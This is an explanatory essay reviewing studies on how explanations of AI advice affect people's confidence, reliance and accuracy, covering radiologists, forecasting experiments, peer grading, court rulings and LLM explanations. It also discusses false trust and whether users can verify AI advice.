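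The most useful number may be one that relates to the case at hand. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but seeing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so a number can help people judge advice even if it doesn't explain how the system works.

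### Giving experts too little to check

An explanation can also be too simple for its audience. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used templates to turn feature importance and counterfactuals into arguments for a diagnosis. The medical experts who read them objected that every case came with the same kinds of argument and that nothing showed how reliable or uncertain the prediction was. Such an argument is quick to read, but a doctor can't use it to tell a routine case from one where the model is close to guessing.

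In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) saw signs of the same problem among machine-learning experts. They added three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, to DashAI, a program that lets people build models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts then used them. The novices mostly rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while the experts were more critical of whether they were detailed and complete enough. With only 20 participants, the overall difference in ratings was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.082). The novices' satisfaction doesn't establish that the explanations suited them, because the professionals who misread the SHAP diagram also had few complaints about it.

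Experts who can't check an explanation may fall back on whether it agrees with what they already think. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor in neonatal care preferred one of the methods because "it fits with my ground truth". Checking for agreement is a reasonable way to spot an absurd explanation, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake, and it could lead a doctor to reject a correct but surprising explanation. A senior nurse in the same study thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. That may be true of explanations that teach, but senior staff are best placed to use explanations that help them find errors.

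More detail doesn't guarantee that users will find problems with a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues showed this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of how data scientists use two tools that are supposed to help them understand their models. One was SHAP, and the other builds a model as a sum of separate effects so that the user can plot what each feature does. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197.

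The researchers had planted common faults in the data for participants to find. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the dataset's average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model then learned to predict higher earnings for people of exactly that age, which appeared in the charts as an odd jump. A data scientist who understood the chart could have used it to trace the fault.

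Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Some used the charts to rationalise suspicious patterns that they should have investigated. Such tools are designed for data scientists, so an engineer who can't see why a customer finds a SHAP chart confusing may be misreading it too.

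In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, adults with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored somewhat higher on what the explanations contained than adults without one (2.74 against 2.46 out of 4), but that background made no significant difference to whether they noticed what was missing.

Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing the technology. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which experienced physicians' diagnoses stayed about as accurate when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. An experienced physician can work out the diagnosis independently and compare it with the AI's. The data scientists could have done something similar by counting how many people in the raw data were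 exactly the average age.

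## When users lose confidence in advice they cannot follow

Physicians who reach their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's will sometimes find that the two disagree. If the AI gives no reasons, they can't easily tell which diagnosis is wrong. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists who faced this problem many times a day.

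The researchers spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They followed 40 radiologists through more than 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. Chest radiologists used AI to look for lung cancer, and breast radiologists used it to look for breast cancer. Pediatric radiologists used it to estimate "bone age", a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three departments' tools were neural networks that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests but gave no explanation for their results. The radiologists formed their own judgement first and then opened the AI's result.

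### Doubt in three hospital departments

When the AI's result matched their own judgment, the radiologists became more confident, and nobody seemed to mind that it came without an explanation. A chest radiologist said that a clear result from the AI "puts a big smile on my face". But in most cases the AI's result differed from theirs, and radiologists in all three departments became less certain. They wanted to know why the lung tool had marked one pale spot but not another that looked the same. The bone-age tool gave ages like 11 years 8 months, and the radiologists, who worked in whole years from a textbook of standard X-rays, did not know where the extra months came from.

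Users doubted themselves as well as the AI. A pediatric radiologist who often disagreed with the tool said, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages". The claim that opaque advice undermines confidence usually refers to confidence in the advice, but advice from a reputable source can also make experts doubt their own skill.

Of the departments, only the chest radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses, and one called the tool "mission-critical". When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist checked three spots that the tool had marked and he had not, then accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two marks as normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". It let the radiologists find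 their own reasons for accepting or rejecting each result, without revealing how the tool worked, and they ended up more certain than they had been before they opened the AI's results.

The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They each saw over 100 patients a day, spent less than three minutes on a case, and regarded the tool as one more thing to click through. The pediatric radiologists had more time but less to look at, only one X-ray of the hand and the textbook, so they rechecked both and usually kept their original answer.

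Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on whether the tool reduces the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can examine. These explanations are plausible, but with only three departments the study can't separate them. It also can't show that the chest radiologists made better use of AI than the others, because the researchers didn't know how patients' health turned out. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks.

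The study also can't show how much an explanation would have helped, because no department had a version of its tool that gave reasons. The bone-age algorithm used in pediatrics can map the areas of the X-ray that most affected its estimate, which could have allowed a comparison, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. Still, the study is good evidence that unexplained disagreement makes experts doubt, and that experts with the time and means to check can overcome that doubt without an explanation.

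### What physicians said they wanted

Long before these tools existed, physicians said they would want reasons. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), which Kass and Finin later cited, reports a survey answered by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who hadn't.

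The physicians rated 15 possible demands on an advisory program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked highest, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. These physicians were therefore willing to tolerate mistakes, perhaps because they expected to catch them if they could see the reasoning. Teach and Shortliffe recommended adapting explanations to what the user already knows, and predicted that "a system that gives dogmatic advice is likely to be rejected".

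The prediction fits the breast radiologists but not the chest radiologists, who depended on a tool that gave them only circles on a scan. The physicians surveyed had to imagine programs that most of them had never used, and people don't always behave as they expect to. To find out whether explanations make people use advice more, researchers have to give the same advice with and without an explanation and compare how much people use it.

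### Measuring how far advice moves someone

A standard measure for this is the *weight of advice*. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 800 units next month. An algorithm forecasts 1,000, and the manager settles on 900. The weight given to the advice is (900 − 800) / (1,000 − 800) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if the manager had stayed at 800 and 1 if the manager had switched to 1,000.

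The measure has some awkward cases. A manager who lowered the estimate to 750 after seeing the advice would score −0.25, which researchers often round up to 0. If the manager's first estimate is already 1,000, the formula divides by zero. Some researchers record this as 0 too, which treats someone who fully agrees with the advice as if they had ignored it.

Weight of advice measures reliance, so it is only indirect evidence of confidence. It also can't show whether users gave the advice appropriate weight unless researchers know how good the advice was.

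### Explaining an algorithm that turns out to be simple

Researchers at the University of Cologne built a tool that advised an equipment manufacturer's planners on which spare parts to stock. The company chose to show planners how the tool worked, expecting that they would then follow its advice more. The project prompted the researchers to test that expectation on a class of 450 students (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021, *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*). About 94% said they would want an algorithm's advice on a management decision, and 95% wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

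The students then had to choose spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. All of them received the same advice, which was the best possible solution. One group was also told that the algorithm ranks the parts by value relative to weight and takes them from the top until the limit is reached. That group followed the advice less often than the group that was told nothing about the algorithm.

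Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It Mystic?*, found the same thing with a forecasting task. Explaining a simple but optimal algorithm helped people understand it better, but they then valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

In their next experiment, Haubitz and colleagues added a complicated algorithm for comparison. They recruited 509 people online and showed each of them the past sales of ten products over ten periods. Participants forecast the next period's demand for each product, saw an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. They earned more if their final forecasts were accurate.

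Every group saw the same advice, but the researchers described its source in three ways. The first group learned only that an algorithm had produced it. The second learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods, and saw the formula. The third learned that the algorithm was a neural network, and saw an introduction to such networks and all the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. The second and third descriptions were both true because the researchers had trained a network that gave the same forecasts as the average.

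| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Complexity of the method (4 = appropriate, lower = too simple) | Not asked | 3.02 | 4.55 |
| Weight of advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecasts, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The people who felt they understood the algorithm best gave its advice the least weight. This was a mistake, because demand varied randomly around a fixed level, which makes the average the best available forecast. The algorithm's error was only 66 units, so every group would have done better to copy it. In the published version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), participants who saw the average explained ignored the advice completely in 42% of their decisions, compared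 with 23% for those who saw no explanation.

The neural network is the more important case here because its explanation was long and technical, and participants on average only slightly agreed that they had understood it. The weight of advice still rose by about six percentage points, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.019). It should have fallen if explanations that people struggle to follow undermine reliance. However, these participants were probably better than most at following instructions, because the researchers excluded 626 of the 1,322 people who agreed to take part for failing a set of comprehension questions on their first attempt. So the experiment can't show how someone who was completely lost would have reacted.

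### The plateau curve

To explain the difference between the two algorithms, Haubitz and colleagues compared each participant's weight of advice with their rating of how appropriate the algorithm's complexity was. The weight of advice rose by about 15 percentage points per step between ratings of 1 (much too simple) and 4 (appropriate), then hardly changed above 4. The researchers call this pattern a *plateau curve*. Once they took these ratings into account, which of the two algorithms a participant had seen no longer made a significant difference.

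The curve suggests that people expect an algorithm to be sophisticated and are disappointed when it isn't, but don't mind if it is more complicated than the task seems to need. However, participants gave their ratings after making their final forecasts, so some may have ignored the advice for another reason and later justified this by calling the method too simple.

Participants may also have had good reason to find the average too simple, because nobody had told them that demand varied around a fixed level. If you suspect that sales are growing, an average of the last ten periods is too simple because it will lag behind. A second experiment in the 2022 article, with at least 500 people, tested something close to this. This time everyone learned at the start that demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level, and the complicated algorithm was now a regression that checks for a trend.

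Explaining the average no longer reduced reliance. The three groups gave the advice similar weight, and their errors did not differ significantly. People who thought a method was too simple still used its advice less, so the curve remained, but far fewer people had reason to think so.

"The algorithm takes the average" looks a lot like MYCIN's accurate but incomplete answer about carbenicillin. It is much easier to understand, but it leaves out why an average is good enough. Adding that reason is the obvious improvement. Hiding the method would also have kept reliance up in the first experiment, and managers may be tempted to do this, but it would also keep people relying on an algorithm that really was too simple for its task.

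### When the decision goes against the user

A forecaster can ignore advice with few consequences. People whose grade, loan or court case depends on an algorithm can't ignore it as easily, and many first take an interest in how it works when they don't like the result.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with a case from a university class. Some students complained because they had a stricter teaching assistant than others and received lower grades. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. Then the instructor published the original and corrected grades side by side, and the students were upset again.

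Kizilcec tested this in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for graders who were too generous, too harsh or unreliable. The 103 students in the experiment had also graded their own essays, which showed what they expected. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if the grade they received was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

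Each learner saw one of three messages, chosen at random, and then answered a set of questions. Kizilcec combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| The grade, described as coming from peers | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts it | 3.70 | 3.72 |
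| The grade, how the algorithm adjusts it, and the individual grades before and after adjustment | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw. Disappointed learners trusted it much less than the others when they saw only the grade. They trusted it about as much as the others when they also saw a description of the method, but their trust fell again when the individual grades were added.

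The description that worked mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few people taking an online course will have understood. But it also said plainly that the system had corrected for bias and for easy or harsh graders. Kizilcec suggests that presenting the adjustment as a fair procedure may have been necessary for this effect. If so, the jargon didn't prevent the reassurance from working and might even have helped.

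Kizilcec offers two explanations for the drop when learners saw the extra figures. The figures may have confused them, since they reported understanding the system less well than those who saw only the description. Or the figures may have turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the grade they disliked. The cause would matter to a bank choosing between a short letter and a detailed one, because a better layout might fix confusion but wouldn't make customers happier with a bad result.

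The result needs repeating with more people because the study divided 103 learners among six groups, and each average comes from a small number of them. The trust score also included a question about how well learners understood the grading, so some of the apparent change in trust may be a change in how well they felt they understood it.

ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a much larger study at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

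When people imagined losing a court case, their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 out of 7 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust in the process was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These results are the clearest support here for the claim that withholding reasons damages confidence, although people may react very differently when they actually lose a case.

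The researchers attributed 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected by the court. An explanation can signal respect even if the reader doesn't follow it. A polite but mostly incomprehensible paragraph might have worked nearly as well, but the study only compared explanations with no explanation.

The fall in appeals is also not clearly good. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people need explanations in order to contest decisions, but here the explanations made people less inclined to contest them. This saves time when the decision is sound, but it leaves some people without a remedy when the decision is wrong.

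Job applicants may also benefit from knowing how an algorithm judges them. *From Opacity to Transparency* compared interviews scored by an algorithm with interviews scored by people. Transparency brought interviewees' stress and their efforts to make a good impression closer to the levels seen with human evaluators. It did less to make the results fair, because evaluators who saw the AI's scores discounted their own judgement, even though those scores couldn't distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

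### Feeling that one understands

In the Cologne experiments, the people who felt they understood the algorithm best relied on it least. Research on medical AI suggests the opposite. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people to find out why patients are reluctant to use algorithms that often outperform doctors (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, 2021).

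Patients prefer doctors to algorithms partly because they see the algorithm as a black box. Most patients don't know how a doctor reaches a diagnosis either. But Cadario and colleagues found that people think they understand doctors' decisions better than they do, so the algorithm seems harder to understand by comparison.

In one of the team's experiments, people rated their understanding of a doctor's decision at 5.31 out of 7 and of an algorithm's at 4.20. They were also less willing to use the algorithm (4.61, against 5.18 for the doctor). After a brief explanation of how each made its decisions, the understanding ratings were almost equal, at 5.79 for the doctor and 5.71 for the algorithm, and willingness to use them was almost identical. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the decisions. After a short explanation, people can feel they understand an algorithm as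 well as a doctor and still be unable to say when it is likely to be wrong.

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues gave people without technical training different explanations of a university admissions algorithm, then measured both their actual understanding and their trust in the algorithm's decisions. Some of the explanations improved understanding, but trust stayed about the same.

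These results may differ because of what people learned when they understood the algorithm. Patients may be reassured to learn that an algorithm examines a mole in roughly the way a dermatologist does. Applicants who learn how an algorithm weighs test scores may agree or disagree with the weights, and if some approve while others object, average trust won't change. The forecasters learned that their algorithm was an average and were unimpressed. This is only an interpretation, since the studies differed in many other ways, including what they asked people to do.

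An essay by Atf and Lewis points out that many studies have found that explanations leave trust unchanged or lower it. They suggest this may be because people already hold opposing views, find the explanation too technical, suspect it is meant to manipulate them, or distrust any explanation from an AI. Only the second of these reasons is about fit with the audience. A company that rewrote its explanations in plainer language would solve that problem, but its customers' trust might still not change.

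### Where the claim holds

Opaque advice most clearly undermines confidence when it contradicts a view people already hold and nobody gives them a reason. The radiologists had already made a diagnosis, the disappointed learners had already graded their own essays, and most people who go to court think they ought to win. In each case the person had a specific disagreement to resolve. When the AI agreed with the radiologists or the grade matched the learners' expectations, the lack of reasons did little or no harm.

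Expertise affects what people can do about their doubt. The chest radiologists could look at the scan again and decide for themselves. A loan applicant who has been refused can't inspect other people's files or rerun the model, so she depends much more on what the bank chooses to send her.

There is much less evidence that people lose confidence when they receive reasons but can't follow them. The forecasters relied slightly more on a neural network they only partly understood, and the description that reassured disappointed learners was full of statistical jargon. The extra figures lowered those learners' trust, perhaps by confusing them, but Kizilcec couldn't rule out the other explanation. For now, a bank would be unwise to assume that customers who can't understand its letters will trust it less, or that customers who still trust it have understood them. Some explanations even lead people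 to follow wrong advice.

Explanations that people understand can also lower confidence if they reveal something disappointing. Whether that is a problem depends on how good the advice is. The forecasters were wrong to turn away from an average that was the best method available. But suppose the bank printed its two-condition rule in full, and the refused applicant realised that it ignored her income, her savings and everything else about her. She would probably lose some confidence in the decision, and with good reason, since the rule is wrong about three times in ten.

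## When explanations raise confidence without understanding

Some explanations make people more confident in an AI's advice without helping them judge it. This matters most when the advice is wrong, because a fluent explanation that users can't check may be enough to convince them.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The officer then reviews another 100 of the same quality, but this time each comes with a well-written paragraph of reasons. These invented figures show what might happen:

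| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 45 | 15 | 16 | 24 | 69 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 51 | 9 | 32 | 8 | 59 |

With the reasons, the officer accepts 83 recommendations instead of 61 and would probably report more confidence in the model. But the officer also makes 41 mistakes instead of 31, and so goes from doing better than the model alone to doing slightly worse.

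The damage depends on how good the model is. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by $a$ and acceptance of wrong advice by $b$, and a share $p$ of the advice is right, then the share of good decisions changes by

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

Here $a$ is 0.10 (from 75% to 85%) and $b$ is 0.40 (from 40% to 80%), so the change is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.40 = −0.10. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same paragraphs would improve decisions by five percentage points, even though they made wrong advice just as convincing as before. So a trial that uses an accurate model and reports only overall accuracy could make blind trust look like a benefit. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this doubt about a group of earlier experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions, but never beyond what the AI achieved alone.

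### Visual puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a visual pattern. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap.

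Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and seeing the explanation left it about the same, at 48.8%. Their confidence in their own answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. The explanations therefore made students more confident without making them more accurate. They didn't make decisions noticeably worse either. When the AI was wrong, students were right about a third of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

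The second experiment gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. One group worked alone and the other four saw an AI's answer, which was right six times out of ten. Some of these students also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. Rejecting a wrong answer still left seven options, so Cohen and colleagues measured "error recovery", which means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the correct one.

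Students who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 students, and each student faced four errors. The explanation group also agreed with more of the AI's right answers (84.2% against 75.8%), which made up for most of the difference. Their overall accuracy was therefore about 57%, compared with 60.5% for the probability group.

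The paper's conclusions have changed since it first appeared. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the original title was "The Persuasion Paradox", and the abstract stated that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". A revision on 18 August 2026 dropped that title but kept both recovery rates. It found no significant difference in recovery across the four kinds of support (p = .055) and concluded that no single kind is best for every task.

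A p-value of .055 means differences this large would appear about one time in 18 if the kind of support had no effect. That is weak evidence, but the design is a bigger problem. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. The language model's mistakes may simply have been harder to correct.

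In the third experiment, the explanations helped. Another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six out of ten. Students who saw its explanations got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They were the only group to outscore the AI. They also recovered from more of its errors, but still fewer than half (47.5%, against 27.5% with the answer alone).

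Cohen and colleagues suggest that students could compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, but had to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The prompts may also have mattered. The researchers asked the model to justify the best choice for the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two on every choice for the law questions, so students could also read about the answers it had rejected.

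### People who can and cannot solve the problem

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations affect users who can't work out the answer themselves. They showed 125 high school graduates problems from a very difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

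One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw one kind of explanation:

- **Reasoning trace:** the text that the model generated before it answered.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, similar to what most commercial chatbots display.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

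Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

For the loan officer, this would be 16/61, or 26%, without reasons and 32/83, or 39%, with them. The real results were less dramatic:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
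|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

These figures do not fully support the paper's abstract, which describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14. Reasoning traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, four points is about four answers, so the small harm from one-sided explanations could be due to chance.

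Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites similar work on checking claims, where seeing a language model argue both for and against a claim may reduce over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence of confidence without understanding. Participants rated the one-sided explanation as helping them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanation after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so it was not a record of how R1 reached its answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). They gave these ratings after judging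 the answer, though, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

Before seeing each answer, participants also reported whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The results differed considerably between these groups. Each cell gives the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets:

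| | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

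People who knew the solution did best with no explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than a coin toss when they saw only the answer. One-sided explanations improved judgements by about 14 points among people who might have solved the problem, but by less than five among people who couldn't. More than half of the answers that this last group accepted were wrong.

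This is roughly what we would expect if an argument helps people who know enough to test it but only persuades the rest. Reasoning traces fit this pattern less well, because they helped people who couldn't solve the problem almost as much as people who might have solved it. The groups were also small, and participants rated their own ability.

### Warning users about a model's limits

A company whose customers can't judge individual answers might instead warn them about the model. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, publicly registering their hypotheses before collecting data. Each participant saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap.

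Participants first saw one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth also had an example of each, and warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same.

Ventura and colleagues expected this warning to bring people's trust closest to the AI's actual performance. But people who saw it trusted individual predictions slightly more than people who saw no examples (0.731 against 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1). They did not differ significantly from people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning, so the warning may have done very little. Its effect on how closely trust matched performance depended on how the researchers measured performance.

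The lesions people happened to see mattered much more than the introductions. Participants received one of five sets of cases, and differences between the sets accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched performance. The introductions added about 3%. People didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them which predictions had been right.

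The study measured trust ratings, not whether people would have acted on the predictions, so it can't show how many wrong predictions they would have accepted. It does suggest a weakness of general warnings. Someone who knows that a blurry photograph can mislead the AI still can't tell whether it has misjudged a particular one. In the study by Wang described earlier, people made better decisions when they saw how an AI had performed on similar past cases, which gave them some information about the current case.

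### Explanations for clinicians

Clinicians have more knowledge to check an explanation against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other groups had help from GPT-4, a language model several generations behind today's, which gave each group either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

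Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who worked alone (by 12.2 percentage points), those who saw the list (by 9.7), and those who saw a single diagnosis (by 7.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The evidence for this is strong only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the list chose its incorrect first entry 63% to 80% of the time, but those who saw a single diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time. So the reasoning made wrong advice no more convincing than a single diagnosis did, but it didn't make errors easier to catch either.

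Part of the advantage over a single diagnosis may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model performed the same in every format, although they note that this excludes cases where its help mattered more.

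Radiologists followed the AI's correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). They may have been comparing the diagnosis with the scan and paying less attention to the reasoning steps. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group.

An average can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images, so the reasoning was roughly "this looks like that".

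The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly at each stage, but their trust in the model didn't. With explanations, six of the ten participants became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

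One of the two who improved most reported that the explanation showed which area the model was looking at. The participant whose estimates deteriorated most also found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Another found the heatmaps "very confusing". Age and clinical experience didn't predict who would benefit, but participants who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those who had improved.

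Some of this variation may have nothing to do with the explanations. No participant repeated the task a third time without explanations, so the study can't separate their effect from practice, tiredness or chance. The participants also had unusually little to check the explanations against, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and have no training in judging it by eye.

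### Whether this user can check this explanation

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the advice, which might account for these mixed results. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, the user must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the user can trace it in a few seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall.

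The same drawing may be useless for a different question. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them helps little, but Fok and Weld predict that the shortest paths to all three would help. The LSAT explanations may have worked for a similar reason, since they covered every answer.

Whether users can verify an answer also depends on what they know. Someone who doesn't know that paths can't cross walls can't check the maze solution, and someone who has forgotten their physics can't check the solution to a physics exam problem. For some decisions, no explanation is enough to let the user verify the answer. A loan officer, for example, can't verify today whether an applicant will repay over the next three years.

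Verifiability is different from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. A model could generate an unfaithful reason after reaching its answer, and that reason would still help a user who could check it. A complete list of the model's thousands of internal weights would be faithful but almost impossible to use.

To support their condition, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. This was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without the explanation.

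Fok and Weld made the classifications behind this striking pattern themselves, after the results were public. It also isn't always obvious whether an explanation allows verification. For example, they classified a set of expert explanations for LSAT questions as not allowing it. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations and found them less useful than the language model's, though both were short written arguments about the same kind of question. If researchers have to see whether an explanation worked before they can tell whether it was verifiable, verifiability doesn't predict much.

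Experiments that deliberately make checking easier or harder avoid this problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) did this with mazes. In one version, the explanation changed colour where the AI's path crossed a wall. The easier the explanation made it to see the mistake, the less people over-relied on the AI. This is good evidence that ease of checking matters, at least for simple tasks that anyone can check.

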